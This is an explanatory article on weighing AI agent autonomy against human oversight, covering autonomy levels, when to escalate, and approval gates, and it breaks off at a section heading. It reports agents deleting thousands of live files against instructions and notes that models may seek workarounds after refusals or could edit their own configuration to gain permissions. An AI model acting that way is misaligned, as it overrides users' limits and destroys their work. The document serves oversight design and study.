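# Balancing the autonomy of AI agents against human oversight

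## Agents, autonomy and the human's place in the loop

An AI agent is an AI model that can take actions as well as produce text. It can run commands, move files, send messages or spend money through software its developers have connected to it. Human oversight of an agent is whatever people do to direct, check and stop it and to repair its mistakes. More oversight usually slows the work, but people notice mistakes before they spread as far.

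Suppose a company pays for forty terabytes of cloud storage. An administrator suspects that half of it is rubbish (old test data, duplicate uploads, folders from projects that ended years ago) and asks an agent to clean it up. The agent lists the folders, opens a sample of files, compares dates and starts to delete. The job might take a person two weeks, but the agent can finish in an afternoon if it doesn't have to wait for approval. If the administrator insists on confirming every deletion, the job takes days, most of them spent approving the removal of obvious rubbish. If the administrator confirms nothing, the agent can misjudge one folder and delete the only copy of the company's tax records before anyone notices.

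Something similar happened in September 2026, according to one developer, who had told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that ten of eleven tasks went without trouble. The last involved rebuilding a test area that held 614 links, each pointing to a folder of the developer's real working files. While clearing the area, the agent treated the links as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted the files they pointed to. It deleted about 55,550 files in all. About 7,300 were meant to be deleted, but the other 48,218 were live work. TechRadar covered the incident under the title *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The details rest on the developer's account alone, and the original Reddit post has since disappeared.

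### What happens when an agent acts

The model in an agent acts on storage only through tool calls, which are requests in a fixed format that name a tool and give the details it needs. A call to delete a folder, for example, names the delete tool and gives the folder's path. A program around the model, called the harness, reads the call and checks whether its permissions allow it. If they do, the harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next call. The cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the harness ends the run.

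The division matters for oversight because the harness is ordinary software. If its permissions exclude the backup folder, the model cannot use the harness to delete the backups, even if its reasoning is mistaken. An instruction to leave the backups alone is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may misread it, or try to follow it but be wrong about which files are the backups.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". Autonomy is therefore a design choice, separate from capability, which is what the agent can accomplish. Developers can give the same model, with the same tools and on the same computer, high or low autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also distinguishes autonomy from agency,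 which depends partly on the tools the agent can use. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has a lot of autonomy and hardly any agency.

A company therefore need not hand over more control just because it has bought a better model. In practice, though, capability and autonomy are harder to separate than on paper, and Feng and colleagues grant that one influences the other. An agent that cannot do the job will need help however its developers set it up. The faster an agent works, the more it could have done in the time it spends waiting for a person.

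The harm from a wrong action depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. Deleting a folder is reversible only if the storage service keeps deleted files, say for thirty days, although the tool call may look identical either way. Those thirty days are the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still easily undo the action. An email to a customer has no such window. In *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, Baba Aissa (2026) reported that Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, said an agent had erased three months of customer data in nine seconds. Wicho (2026), in *Cruce de cables*, describes what appears to be the same incident and adds that the loss proved temporary. The makers of a television series seem to have fared worse, losing months of work according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

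Checking the finished result comes too late for errors like these. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) add in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that testing before release also leaves gaps, because nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. They conclude that somebody has to assess an agent's actions while it is running.

A reviewer, whether a person or another program, can err by allowing a harmful action or by blocking a harmless one. The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer blocks, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer blocks. Suppose the storage agent proposes 1,010 deletions, 10 of them harmful, to a reviewer with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The reviewer blocks 9 of the harmful deletions and lets 1 through, but also blocks 50 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so only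 9 of the 59 blocked deletions are harmful. That share is low more because harmful deletions are rare than because the reviewer is careless.

Neither number is very informative on its own. A reviewer who blocks every action has a perfect catch rate, but the agent gets nothing done. The catch rate also gives every action equal weight, so missing the deletion of a stray log file lowers it as much as missing the deletion of the tax records.

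### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, an action waits until a person has decided on it. The harness shows the delete command to the administrator and runs it only if the administrator approves. With a human on the loop, the agent acts while a person watches and can interrupt. If the administrator steps away, the agent keeps deleting, whereas with a human in the loop it would wait for approval. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts and nobody is in a position to step in, though someone may read the log later.

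These phrases are older than AI agents, and Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three lines of work. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to keep an automated system from doing unintended harm. Engineers call this supervisory control, in which a machine runs by itself for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. In machine learning, people in the loop label data or correct a system's outputs, and developers train the system further on those corrections. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human in the loop authorises the use of force. A user who clicks "approve" on an agent's request may be doing all three jobs at once.

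The weapons debate supplied the sharpest definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command as in-the-loop weapons, and robots whose actions a human operator can override as on-the-loop weapons. Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) applies the same terms to the categories in the US military's directive on autonomous weapons, but this is an interpretation. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the Pentagon's policy never uses the phrase "human in the loop" and does not require a human in the loop, although a four-star general and the defence press had both spoken as if it required one.

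A commentary in War on the Rocks suggests dropping loop language for weapons because it falsely implies that a human oversees the system continuously. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was technically on the loop but their supervision was so limited that they were effectively out of it. The same test is useful for software, since an administrator with a stop button is effectively out of the loop when a deletion takes nine seconds.

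Human-factors researchers use "out of the loop" in another sense, to describe the operator's state. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes out-of-the-loop problems as failures of performance that arise when automation leaves a person too little involved, and presents intermediate levels of automation as a possible remedy. A person with every permission needed to intervene can therefore still be out of the loop because they have lost track of what the machine is doing.

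The idea of intermediate levels of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater vehicles. Others later applied its ten-level scale to aviation. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it acts, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the human. *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, a later book, says the scale was a response to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not. It also defends the scale against the complaint that it gives designers no guidance, saying that this was never its purpose.

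### Five levels for the user of an agent

Feng and colleagues instead base their scale on the user's role. They illustrate it with an agent that researches the economic effects of generative AI, changing the user's role while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. The storage clean-up example shows the same differences with more at stake.

At level 1 the user is an operator. The administrator browses the storage, decides what counts as rubbish and chooses where to begin. The agent can summarise a folder, list the largest files or draft a delete command, and it may offer suggestions unasked, but it carries nothing out until the administrator accepts it. The administrator needs no special control to stop the agent, because it runs nothing that the administrator did not start.

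At level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan and the administrator edits it, removing the backups from it, reserving the legal archive for a human and leaving the duplicates to the agent. The two then work in parallel and can see each other's progress. If the agent keeps scanning the same folder, the administrator can take over that task at any moment and finish it by hand.

At level 3, the user is a consultant and may no longer be able to take direct control. The agent plans and works for long stretches, then asks questions that only the administrator can answer, such as whether a project has really ended or whether the finance department still needs exports from seven years ago. The administrator steers by sending messages, and can still pause the run or ask the agent to change or repeat an earlier step. Much now depends on whether the agent asks about the right folders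 at the right time.

At level 4 the user is an approver. Before the run, the administrator specifies which actions need approval, such as permanent deletion. The agent displays its plan without asking for comments, then returns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password, or reaches an action that needs approval. While a level 3 agent might ask how long the company wants to keep old invoices, a level 4 agent picks seven years and asks for a yes or a no. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to recognise which actions are consequential. If an administrator forgot to list "change who can read this folder", the agent could open the payroll files to the whole company without asking.

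At level 5 the user is an observer, who can only read the activity log or use an emergency off-switch that ends all the agent's activity. The user cannot tell the agent to skip one part of a task and carry on with the rest. When a level 5 agent meets an obstacle, it keeps trying other routes. This is useful after a network error, but alarming when the obstacle is a permission that somebody set for a reason. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, and others hold that nobody should build fully autonomous agents at all. Feng and colleagues make an exception for sealed test environments, and perhaps for work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

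Levels of autonomy don't correspond exactly to the human's place in the loop. A level 4 agent has a human in the loop for the actions on the list, but not for the rest unless someone happens to be watching. A company can also use different levels for different parts of a job. The storage agent could read and sort files at level 5, move them to a recoverable bin at level 4, and leave a human operator to empty the bin.

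A lower level of autonomy does not guarantee lower risk either. The level describes the user's role but gives little indication of how well the user performs it. Feng and colleagues use the example of an agent that earns money. If a level 4 agent needs only one simple approval to do what a level 5 agent does alone, the two carry similar risks.

### Reading autonomy from the code

Finding out how much autonomy people grant agents in practice requires a way to measure it. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to score autonomy by inspecting the source code of the harness, which they call "orchestration" or "scaffolding" software, without running the agent. This approach is cheap and avoids the risk of the agent doing damage during the assessment, such as deleting files.

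They worked with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, and scored five attributes on a three-level scale. Two concern impact: which actions the agent can take, from conversation only to running arbitrary code, and how open its environment is. The other three concern oversight: how tightly the developer has bounded the interactions between agents, whether the agents consult a human, and whether anyone can see what the system is doing. Some scores come almost directly from a setting. For example, AutoGen's human input setting can be "always", "terminate" or "never", and "never" earns the highest autonomy score.

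Three researchers scored ten applications this way. Eight got the highest score for actions and seven the highest for lack of human involvement, while all ten kept logs. The raters' overall agreement was a respectable 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed least on actions, at only 0.30, partly because developers add their own tools, which don't appear in the framework's settings. This low agreement matters because a worried administrator would first want to know what an agent can do.

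An agent's settings can also be misleading about how much human oversight it has. An AutoGen agent set to "always" asks for human input after every step, but it may continue after a delay if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. The code then looks like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but the agent behaves more like level 6. In other applications, the human talks to one agent while several others work in the background without consulting anyone. Cihon and colleagues also raise the harder question of whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after each mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which actions the approval covers.

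Feng and colleagues object that code does not show how user and agent interact. They propose running the agent alone on a set of tasks, adding human help step by step until it succeeds, and assigning its autonomy level by the least help it needed. But this method would give a low level both to an agent that fails alone because it is incompetent and to one that fails alone because it is waiting for permission, two cases the definition was meant to distinguish.

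The most useful finding of the code inspection may be an incidental one, that most of the developers left AutoGen's default settings for human oversight unchanged. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a container, an isolated space on the machine. Ten applications are a small sample, but they suggest that whoever writes the defaults of a popular harness sets the autonomy of many agents that others deploy.

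### Preventing, interrupting and undoing harm

An automatic reply that lets an agent continue when nobody answers is the opposite of fail-safe design. In a fail-safe system, a fault, a lost connection or a missing answer leads to a state that does little harm. The standard example is the air brake on a train. A pipe carries compressed air along the train, and the brakes stay off as long as the pressure holds. If the train breaks in two and the hose tears, the pressure falls. Valves on the wagons then apply the brakes using air stored on board, without anyone having to notice the break or send a signal.

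For the storage agent, the equivalent is a harness that treats an unanswered request as a refusal. But stopping is not always harmless. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave half the records in each place, and a train that brakes automatically in a burning tunnel may trap its passengers near the fire. The designer has to work out which state does the least harm for each task, and make the system default to it without human action.

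Oversight can prevent harm, interrupt it or undo it. Prevention blocks an action before it runs, and its success depends on the catch rate. Interruption stops the agent partway, so it depends on how quickly someone notices and reacts compared with how quickly the agent works. If the September agent kept an even pace, it deleted about 470 working files a second, so an observer who needed ten seconds to understand the screen and press stop would have lost about 4,700 of them. Undoing harm requires a surviving copy and someone who notices the loss within the reversibility window. It also works only for some harms, since an administrator can restore a deleted folder but can't make a published one private again once strangers have read it.

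The three can make up for one another's weaknesses. Let prevention block a share $c$ of the harm, let interruption save a share $i$ of what gets through, and let repair restore a share $u$ of what remains. The share left over is

$$(1-c)(1-i)(1-u).$$

With $c = 0.9$, $i = 0.2$ and $u = 0.95$, that comes to 0.4% of the original harm. Without repair it would be 8%, twenty times as much. Good backups can therefore justify less strict approval requirements, at least for deletions.

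Multiplying the rates is valid only if each measure keeps the same rate on the cases the previous one missed, and a single mistake can defeat several measures at once. The developer in the September case had a Git repository, which stores earlier versions of files and normally lets programmers recover lost ones. According to InternetUA, the agent deleted the repository's stored contents in the same clean-up, though the list of file names survived.

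## When an agent should act and when it should ask

Only some of the storage agent's deletions are worth asking the administrator about. Escalation means passing a decision from the agent or its harness to a person, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how two expected losses compare.

### The rule for a single action

Suppose the agent is about to delete one folder. Let $q$ be the chance that the deletion is harmful and $L$ the loss if it is. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is $qL$.

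Asking has three costs. The company pays $c$ for the reviewer's time and the delay, whatever the answer. If the deletion is harmful, the reviewer catches it with probability $d$, the catch rate, so an expected loss of $q(1-d)L$ remains. If it is harmless, the reviewer may still refuse it, with probability $f$, the false alarm rate. The company then loses the benefit $B$ of the deletion, which adds $(1-q)fB$. The agent should therefore ask when

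$$qL > c + q(1-d)L + (1-q)fB.$$

Subtracting $q(1-d)L$ from both sides gives

$$qdL > c + (1-q)fB.$$

The left side is the harm the reviewer prevents on average, and the right side is what the question costs on average.

Suppose the chance of harm is 1%, a review costs \$2, the reviewer wrongly refuses 3% of harmless deletions, and each wrong refusal costs \$20. The right side is then about \$2.59. The table compares a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful deletions with one who catches 13.6%, the rate human reviewers achieved in one experiment.

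| Loss if harmful | Catch rate | Harm prevented | Cost of asking | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | 90% | \$9.00 | \$2.59 | ask |
| \$1,000 | 13.6% | \$1.36 | \$2.59 | act |
| \$10,000 | 90% | \$90.00 | \$2.59 | ask |
| \$10,000 | 13.6% | \$13.60 | \$2.59 | ask |

With \$1,000 at stake, asking is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 26% of harmful deletions. With \$10,000 at stake, asking is better than acting alone in both cases, but in the last row the agent should do neither and leave the folder alone. The weak reviewer would reduce the expected loss only from \$100 to \$86.40, and the deletion is worth just \$20 if it goes well. The inequality compares asking with acting, so somebody also has to check that the action is worth taking at all.

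With a perfect reviewer, the rule simplifies to asking whenever $q > c/L$. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives this version in terms of the agent's chance of being right, which must be at least $1 - c/L$ for the agent to act alone. If a mistake costs four times as much as a question, the threshold is 75%. If a question costs \$2 and a mistake costs \$1,000, the threshold is 99.8%.

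*Knowing When to Ask* (2026) covers a different arrangement, in which a more capable "senior" takes over the job instead of approving or refusing one action. At the last step, the agent should hand over if its chance of being right is lower than the senior's chance minus $c/L$, where $c$ is the cost of handing over. A mediocre senior can make matters worse, because the senior's mistakes replace the agent's.

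The analysis so far treats each action separately, which is too simple, partly because later actions build on earlier mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm from each unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. Without that growth, the optimal policy is to review everything or nothing. With it, an agent whose basic harm per action is only a third of the review cost should still send about a fifth of its actions to review, and an agent whose basic harm is 0.8 of the review cost should send nearly all of them. These figures depend on parameters chosen for illustration, but they show why $L$ should include the damage to later steps.

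Second, the catch rate may fall as questions accumulate. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. On 125 deliberately difficult actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through when the reviewer saw everything, but only 42% when the reviewer saw 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the decline, so the simulation doesn't measure how quickly real people tire, but it suggests that $c$ should include the attention a question takes away from later ones, as well as the delay to other agents waiting for the same person.

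### Triggers that developers use

Turan points out that developers usually rely on intuition to decide when an agent should pause, because agent frameworks let them pause it but give them no way to tell whether their policy for doing so is any good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) combines three common triggers into one rule. The agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible actions, or the action costs more than the agent may spend without approval.

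A list of irreversible actions is a rough substitute for $L$, because an action is either on the list or not, so an email to one colleague gets the same treatment as an email to forty thousand customers. The list also omits reversible actions that are expensive, such as taking an online shop down for an afternoon. And it doesn't include $q$, so an agent that must ask before every permanent deletion will ask about a temporary file it created a minute ago.

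Lists are still easy to defend when the possible loss is very large. If a mistake would cost \$1 million and the other figures stay the same, even the reviewer who catches 13.6% is worth asking once the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 52,000. Hardly anyone can estimate a probability that small, so it makes sense to ask every time. The harness can also enforce a list.

Spending limits can also substitute for $L$, but only where the harm is the money spent. They would not stop an agent from deleting the tax records, which costs nothing at the time. A limit of \$100 per purchase also permits fifty purchases of \$99 unless the harness caps the total, and it blocks a \$150 purchase that the company could return the next day for a full refund.

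A confidence threshold substitutes for $q$, and any fixed threshold implies a particular ratio of $L$ to $c$. Roitman recommends setting the threshold by the stakes, and suggests escalating when confidence is below 0.9 for a medical agent and below 0.5 for one that summarises content. With a perfect reviewer, 0.9 is the right threshold only if a mistake costs ten times as much as a question. That ratio seems far too low for a medical error, although not every failed task harms a patient. For the storage agent with the 90% reviewer, a threshold of 0.9 is right for a loss of about \$28.

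None of the three triggers depends on how often the reviewer catches mistakes. They are also joined with "or", so the agent never multiplies the probability of a loss by its size. Suppose an action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying \$1 million of data, an expected loss of \$1,000. If the action costs nothing to run and nobody has listed it, an agent that is 99.9% confident will go ahead without asking.

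### Confidence as an estimate of risk

A confidence threshold also requires a confidence figure that reflects how often the agent is right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models using records of human decisions. Each model predicted what a person had done, such as whether a hotel guest cancelled or a lender approved a loan, then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate. To separate a model's caution from its estimate of its own accuracy, they first supplied an accuracy figure with each case and estimated the level at which the model would escalate half the time.

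That threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini and over 100% for two other models, so those two would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right. The threshold did not consistently rise or fall with model size. It was 56% for the smaller of two Qwen3.5 models and 81% for the larger, but 91% for GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini. A company that replaces one model with another may therefore change how often its agent asks, even if it changes no settings.

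The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Averages can hide errors in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

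Better prompts helped somewhat. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a mistake cost four times as much as a question and let it reason for longer, the share of correct escalation decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. Training helped more. They trained the smaller Qwen model to read the accuracy figure, work out the expected cost and compare it with the cost of asking. Its decisions became almost perfect, even on a film-recommendation task left out of the training. But when they withheld the figure, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%. Its arithmetic was still correct, but where a mistake cost four times as much as a question, only 48% to 68% of its decisions were right. A model can therefore learn to apply the inequality without being able to estimate $q$.

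Even an accurate confidence figure may be a poor estimate of $q$, because it usually refers to success at the task as the model understands it, while $q$ also covers harm outside that understanding. An agent that mistakes links for ordinary folders, as in the September incident, has no reason to report doubt about deleting them.

People may not agree on what counts as harmful either. Turan had a language model play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. Real reviewers might agree more or less than simulated ones, but a company that wants a usable $q$ has to decide whose definition of harm to use.

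### What a question is worth when instructions are unclear

Often the agent's main problem is that it doesn't know what the person wants. Since the 1960s, decision theorists have had a measure of how much an answer would help, called the value of information. It is how much better a decision turns out, on average, if the answer to a question is known beforehand.

Suppose the administrator says "delete the old projects", and there is a 70% chance that "old" means finished and a 30% chance that it means untouched for a year. Deleting the right folders is worth \$100, and deleting the wrong ones costs \$200. If the agent acts on the likelier meaning, it gains $0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 200 = 10$ dollars on average. If it asks first, it gains \$100 either way, minus the cost of asking. The agent should therefore ask if doing so costs less than \$90, as almost any question would.

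If the agent instead moves the folders to a recoverable bin, a mistake costs only \$5. Acting on the more likely meaning then gains \$68.50 on average, so the answer to the agent's question is worth \$31.50, about a third as much as before, even though the agent is just as unsure.

In general, let $U(\theta, a)$ be the value of action $a$ if the person's true wish is $\theta$. The value of a question with possible answers $y$ is

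$$\mathrm{VoI} = \sum_y p(y)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)\mid y] \;-\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[U(\theta,a)],$$

and the agent should ask if this exceeds $c$. If every possible answer leads to the same action, the value is zero, however uncertain the agent is.

The rule for approvals has almost the same form, with $qdL - (1-q)fB$ as the value of the reviewer's answer. Unlike the value of an answer that the asker is free to ignore, this value can be negative even before subtracting the time and effort of asking, because a harness that obeys every refusal loses out if the reviewer refuses too many harmless actions.

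*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns this calculation into a procedure that a language model can carry out during a conversation. The model lists what the user might want and estimates how likely each possibility is. It then drafts a few questions with fixed answers, such as yes or no, and estimates how likely each answer is and how hearing it would change the probabilities. It asks the question whose value most exceeds the burden of asking it, or acts if no question is worth the burden.

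This method was tested with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The model had to identify an animal out of 100 possibilities for a reward of 1, diagnose one of 15 diseases for a reward of 10, choose a flight for a user after seeing their five earlier choices, and shop online from a request with details removed. The method was compared with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold.

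Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Two games show how it differs from a 90% confidence threshold, which was too demanding for a trivial animal-guessing game and too lax for a medical diagnosis. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions with the correct guess, an alpaca, at 55% confidence. The threshold would have taken nine more questions to reach the same answer. In the diagnosis, the threshold would have stopped at question nine with the wrong disease, while the method continued to question 13 and changed its diagnosis.

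The method's advantage shrank or vanished when the penalty for asking a question was high. With Gemini on the two guessing games, it beat the best alternative by 1.36 points when the penalty was 0.05 per question. At 0.10 it lost by 0.90 points, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The model presumably overestimated how much its questions would help, since its probabilities for the diseases were poorly calibrated. The experiments also applied the same penalty to every question, while a real user is likely to find the tenth more annoying than the first.

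### A robot that can act, look or ask

The tradeoff between acting and asking is easier to see when a wrong guess has a physical consequence. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (September 2026), Pathak and Krishna simulated a robot arm that had just failed to pick up or place an object. The robot could either make the repair that matched its own diagnosis or first ask a person what had gone wrong.

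They counted a correct repair as 1 retry, a wrong one as 11, including the eventual correct repair, and a question as 3. The person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives a useless answer 15% of the time and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability $p$, acting averages $11 - 10p$ retries. Asking averages $6 - 1.5p$, which still depends on $p$ because the robot uses its own diagnosis after a useless answer. Asking therefore takes fewer retries on average when $p$ is below about 0.59, and acting takes fewer when $p$ is above it.

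A robot that is right 40% of the time should therefore ask, because its expected loss is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts. One that is right 80% of the time should act, because its expected loss is then 3.0, compared with 4.8 if it asks. The threshold for acting falls sharply as the penalty for asking rises, from 0.82 at a penalty of 1 to 0.24 at a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

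Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to six open models that can read images, all small by current standards. None adjusted sensibly to the stated penalty for asking. Three always asked, whatever the penalty, and Llama asked in only 19% to 29% of cases even when the penalty was low. The models' stated confidence was useless as a guide. On failed grasps, one model always gave its confidence as 50, and another always gave 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Pathak and Krishna conclude that developers should base the decision to ask on explicit penalties and on accuracy measured beforehand for each type of failure.

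The robot could also get information from its own sensors instead of asking a person. Simple classifiers trained on the camera images identified the cause of a failed grasp at most 55% of the time, but one trained on the force sensors in the wrist and gripper managed 99%. When the researchers gave the models the force readings as ten lines of text, four of the six made better diagnoses than they had from images. With access to those readings, these models often wouldn't have needed to ask a person. A storage agent can similarly check whether a folder is really a link, or list what a command would delete before running it.

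An agent may also misunderstand a correct answer. After asking, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right cause 79% of the time when the person used the same words as the robot's list of causes, but 54% of the time when the person described the same fault indirectly. Such misunderstandings lower the value of asking, and none of the formulas above includes this effect.

### When a clarification comes too late

Unlike a robot that has just failed, an agent working through a hundred steps has no obvious moment to ask, and it may be far along before it notices that it misunderstood. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a clarification still helps at different points in a task.

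The study tested four models in more than 6,000 runs, using 84 task variants with information missing from the instructions. The missing information could be the goal (what to produce), the input (where the data is), a constraint (a rule or limit) or context. Each model first ran with the full instructions to establish how many actions the task needed. In separate runs, it received the missing information after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that number, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agent couldn't ask for the information sooner, so the design separates the value of an answer from the agent's skill at noticing that it needs one.

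The table covers two of the three test collections, MCP-Atlas (short tasks that involve several tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs). It gives the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
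| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Constraint, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, clarifying the goal 10% of the way through a task helped almost as much as clarifying it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet and the models assumed a different file format. When the clarification came at 10%, the models got the format right. At the halfway point, two of the three had to discard three to five actions, and by 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format. Missing inputs did less damage early on, partly because an agent can search for something like a database table itself.

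Gulati and colleagues report that a clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. Their figures weakly support this for MCP-Atlas but contradict it for SWE-Bench Pro, where even an answer 90% of the way through beat no answer for goals, inputs and constraints. This may be because code edits are easy to redo, but the study didn't test that. Each figure is based on only 18 to 31 pairs of task and model, and there were too few context tasks to say much about them. In the third collection, of simulated office work, the models failed so often even with full instructions that the timing of a clarified goal made no reliable difference.

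Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, when clarification came 90% of the way through, 22% of the agent's earlier actions were ones a fully instructed agent would not have taken, compared with none when it came at 10%. *Knowing When to Ask* also favors early questions, but for a different reason. Its threshold for handing over is higher at the start of a task because an agent that carries on alone still has all the remaining steps to complete.

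Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask questions in 300 office sessions, and the models didn't ask early. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although it was warned that critical information might be missing and told to use the question tool.

A harness could correct some of this by making the agent confirm the goal before its first tool call that changes anything, but it can't move every question to the start. The storage agent may not discover that a folder contains the only copy of the tax records until it is about to delete the folder.

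## Approval before an action runs

An approval gate is the part of an agent's harness that can hold back an action, just before it takes effect, until a human has decided on it. For example, when a storage agent tries to delete a folder of tax records, the gate can hold the call until the administrator approves or rejects it. The administrator can judge the deletion only from what the request shows.

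### From a proposed call to an executed one

Suppose the model calls the delete tool on a folder in the finance directory. The harness first checks the call against the permission rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that require asking for approval, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If the administrator has allowed deletions in general but denied them in the finance directory, the harness refuses the call without asking anyone. Developers can also add their own small program, called a hook, to inspect each call. Anthropic says a hook can block a call, but its approval doesn't override a deny rule.

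Applying refusals first is easy to get wrong. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) turns 30 design decisions into testable rules and uses them to test a harness that Joshi built. The harness did not always apply refusals first, and it did not read every shell command exactly as the shell would. The second failure matters because a short command can start a script that does far more than the command's text suggests. One remedy is to read commands strictly when approving them and more loosely when refusing them, so that an odd but harmless command leads to a question.

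*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes simple rules for scientists' coding agents. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory and before submitting any job. Without the restriction on writing, the agent could edit its own configuration and give itself more permissions.

If a rule requires the agent to ask a person for approval, the harness saves the run and pauses it. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* shows that an application built with the company's agent software can write the paused run to disk and load it later from a different process. The system in *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) saves the conversation and the files before it announces the request, so the work still exists when someone answers. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can continue with other tasks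 while a request is pending.

The harness then shows the request to the person. The model often writes the description and may make a dangerous command sound safe, so Joshi puts the harness's reason for requiring approval above the model's description. Invisible characters can also disguise a command unless the harness displays them as codes.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets the administrator approve the call, edit it (for example, to name a different folder), reject it with a reason, or reply in place of the tool. A reply suits a call that only asks the user for information. LangChain warns against using a reply to refuse an action, because the model receives it as the result of a successful call. If the administrator refused the deletion this way, the storage agent would carry on as if it had deleted the folder.

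The wording of a refusal matters too. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites the model to retry or look for a workaround, and recommends telling it who refused and making clear that the action did not happen. Joshi leaves open whether models still try the same action in another form after such a message.

Before running an approved call, the harness has to check that it is still the call the person saw. If several requests are open and the harness tracks only one "current" request, a click meant for one may approve another. OpenAI's software ties each approval to the identifier of a single call. *Agent-First Tool API* goes further by storing the complete call and executing the stored copy. Neither precaution helps if the files the call acts on change. A folder that held old test data on Friday may hold a colleague's new work on Monday, under the same name. If approvals take hours or days,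 the harness should also recheck the files.

Once the check succeeds, the harness runs the call and returns the result, and the model continues. The mechanism seems reliable. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models on 100 simulated retail cases, running each case once with an approval and once with a rejection. GPT-6.1-Sol completed 96 of the approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100. None of the 300 rejected actions took effect, although with only 100 cases per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as 3.7%.

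### If nobody answers

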